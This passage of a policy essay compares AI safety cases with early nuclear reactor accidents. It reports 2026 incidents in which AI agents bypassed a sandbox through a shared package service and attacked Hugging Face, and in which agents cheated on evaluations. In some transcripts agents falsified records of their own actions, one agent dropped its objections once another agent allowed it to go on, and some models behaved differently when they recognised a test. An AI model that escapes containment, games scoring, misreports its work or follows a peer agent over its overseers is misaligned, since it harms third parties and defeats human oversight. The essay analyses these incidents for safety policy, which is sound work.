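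The proposed guidelines include removing training tasks that reward cheating, attacking the company's sandboxes to find weaknesses, keeping records that nobody can alter, and tracking whether models recognise tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. They are not yet a safety case by the York definition because they leave out the setting in which people will use the model.

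OpenAI had filled part of that gap by November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to outside users. The company also concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access. This is the published arrangement that comes closest to the fourth premise.

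The effect of such a rule depends on how it defines an increase in scale. For a reactor, the licence could state a number of megawatts. The internal model behind most of the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model in the same tests, so a rule based on size might not have required a new review. But the internal model's agents were unusually persistent, many ran at once, and they had fewer safeguards. A useful rule would also have to count longer runs, more copies, wider access and weaker safeguards as increases in scale.

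Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes an older approach, in which a developer promises to have specified protections in place if a model can do some dangerous thing, and to delay the model if they are not ready. This avoids holding up models that pose no such risk. But somebody has to discover the dangerous ability first, and the first premise is that tests sometimes miss what they are designed to find. A safety case requires the developer to argue that the model is safe whether or not a test finds danger.

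The main objection to safety cases is that nobody knows how to write a convincing one. Kasirzadeh argues that companies set their danger thresholds without rigorous justification, and that deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave are fundamentally limited as evidence. A developer could produce a long document that satisfies a checklist but proves little. SL-1 had a hazards report, but it described a core that no longer existed.

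This objection is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof, but a weaker reason not to require one, because writing the argument down makes its assumptions visible. Anyone writing a safety case for the July tests would have had to claim that agents could not communicate or reach the internet. The observations in May contradicted both claims. Whether that contradiction would have stopped the tests depends on whether the people who saw the agents' messages knew about the claims and could halt a run. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who may halt a run, and expects staff to pause one if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

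### Outside judgement

A developer that justifies an increase only to itself is in the same position as the AEC's Idaho office, which accepted SL-1's higher power without a new review. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls for mandatory national safety rules. But the company doesn't want a licensing system like the one for private reactors. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (thezvi) reproduces its proposal that CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, should test the most capable models and recommend protections, but not "approve or block deployments". A developer could therefore still deploy a model after a bad evaluation.

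The company can argue that officials know too little about these models to license them well, and that a veto would slow useful ones. The AEC's record partly supports this, since it formally approved Fermi 1 without catching the loose zirconium. But the record also shows that outside reviewers can change a developer's behaviour before an accident, as when the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards withheld its full support until it had better data.

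Independent investigation has begun, though only with the companies' consent. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigation did not cover its planned repairs. They report no important omissions beyond those they mention. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR has since agreed with Anthropic on an initial eight-week inquiry with much wider access. According to The Decoder, METR wants such inquiries to trace the causes of an incident and check whether the developer's repairs address them.

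Outsiders can also review a developer's evidence when there has been no accident. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI's account of a training error. This is a small example of review by a qualified person who does not work for the operator, which SL-1 lacked in its last two years.

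### The case for learning through release

OpenAI draws a more optimistic lesson from its long-running model. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that test conditions will never quite match real use. It therefore recommends releasing a system to a few people, watching it, pausing when something goes wrong, turning each failure into a new test, and widening access once the fixes work. On this view, holding a model back until it seems safe doesn't make it safe, because the developer still lacks the information that use would provide. In July the company reported no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access.

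This is a good argument for gradual release, and the SL-1 and Fort St. Vrain prototypes would have been more useful if their owners had followed it. But OpenAI published it on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. OpenAI had applied the new safeguards to internal use of one model, but evaluations elsewhere in the company ran without them, and learning from use helps only if developers apply the lessons wherever else they are relevant.

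In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by contrast, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, and to spread over decades, as those did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the products people build with them and from the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators demand evidence. The delay gives society time to find and correct faults.

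They also hold that a model's safety depends partly on where it is used, because the same output can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. They would therefore put most protections where people use AI, and prepare institutions to withstand failures. They are wary of rules that restrict who may develop powerful models, because such rules could concentrate control in a few companies and create single points of failure.

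The July evidence partly supports them. The surrounding software made a hundredfold difference to the models' behaviour, and many of the remedies, such as isolating networks and watching logs, are ordinary computer security. But slow adoption did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents reached it from a developer's own research systems before anyone had adopted the model behind the attack. On this evidence, the case for making developers justify an increase is strongest for training and testing, where the public gets no benefit from speed and outsiders have not agreed to the risk.

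### Where the comparison is weakest

Software is much easier to test repeatedly than a reactor. General Electric had to study the SL-1 explosion from wreckage, simulations and a spare rod blade. Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from the middle of the original incident, change its input, and run it again. The company also scanned about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Software patches are also quick, whereas Fermi 1 took almost four years to return to service.

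These advantages make it reasonable to allow AI developers more trials than reactor builders had, but they don't make the evidence easy to interpret. Wijk and colleagues had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, though only on a small scale.

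A fault in a reactor design spreads only as fast as people can build plants, but a developer can give a new AI model to millions of users in a day, and every copy has the same faults. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can repair all the copies at once. It can't do that after publishing the model for anyone to download, so the third premise is weakest for open models. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

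Unlike reactor fuel, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Sharma's *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* summarises a warning from the International AI Safety Report 2026 that models may perform safely in controlled evaluations but differently in wider use.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the 30% figure might overstate how often they would do it on a real network. It might also be a fair estimate, since Mythos 5 had made the same statement when the network was real. A reactor test can fail to reproduce the conditions of service, as at Fort St. Vrain, but reactor engineers did not have to allow for a system that might act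 differently because it believed it was being tested.

The greatest difference is that AI has no equivalent of reactor physics. No calculation comparable to the reactor period formula or Fermi 1's heat balance can predict how often a model will ignore a restriction from how it was trained. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not identify a single root cause.

With so little theory, developers have to learn more from running their systems, which strengthens the first two premises. The lack of theory weakens confidence in the third, because nobody can calculate how far a small trial is from a dangerous threshold. It also makes the fourth harder to satisfy, since a developer can't show by calculation that the next step is safe. Developers should therefore take smaller steps and claim less for each one. This takes longer, and a step that looks small could still have large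 effects.

### Which gaps have an AI counterpart

The reactors showed five kinds of gap between analysis and operation. Documented AI cases match some of them much better than others.

| Gap | Closest AI case | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| A supporting system spreads trouble | OpenAI's shared package service | Documented |
| One human action defeats the only barrier | The open connection in Anthropic's exercises | Documented |
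| Behaviour appears only at larger scale | Greater persistence in long-running models | Documented, but the threshold is unknown |
| A safety addition causes the failure | A reward for honesty that had the wrong effect | Documented only in a minor form |
| The system changes after its review | Models that lose track of instructions in long sessions | Analogy |

The package service is the closest match because, like Fort St. Vrain's water bearings, it did a necessary job but connected parts that its owners wanted to keep separate. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but flaws in the service let the agents bypass it.

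Anthropic says it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. One mistake in that configuration was enough to cause the failure, as one lift of the control rod was at SL-1. SL-1's excursion was too fast for anyone to stop, but each of the Claude runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a person or an automatic monitor could have stopped them if either had been watching.

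Good evidence also supports the effect of scale. Earlier OpenAI models gave up at barriers that the long-running model got past, and in July some agents took greater risks as they spent more effort on reasoning. Fort St. Vrain's staff could draw a line on a graph and keep the reactor below it, but nobody has drawn a similar line for a model's persistence, and where it falls may depend on the task as much as on the model.

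The clearest example of a safety addition that does harm is a small one. Anthropic had rewarded a model in training for honesty, and the model learned to earn the reward by adding too many disclaimers. Staff noticed and discarded that part of the training. The July attack is a more dramatic but looser parallel. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents soon had the answers they needed, but kept going because they expected the scoring system to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scoring system did not check for this. The expectation of a safeguard prolonged the attack, but the agents had begun cheating before it became a concern.

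None of the 2026 incidents closely resembles SL-1's loss of boron. A finished model is a file that doesn't wear out, and none of the incidents involved a model that passed a review and then gradually lost its protection in service. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and an agent in the Hugging Face attack dropped its objections after another agent gave it permission to continue. But both changes ended with the run in which they occurred, whereas the damage to SL-1's core persisted from one start-up to the next.
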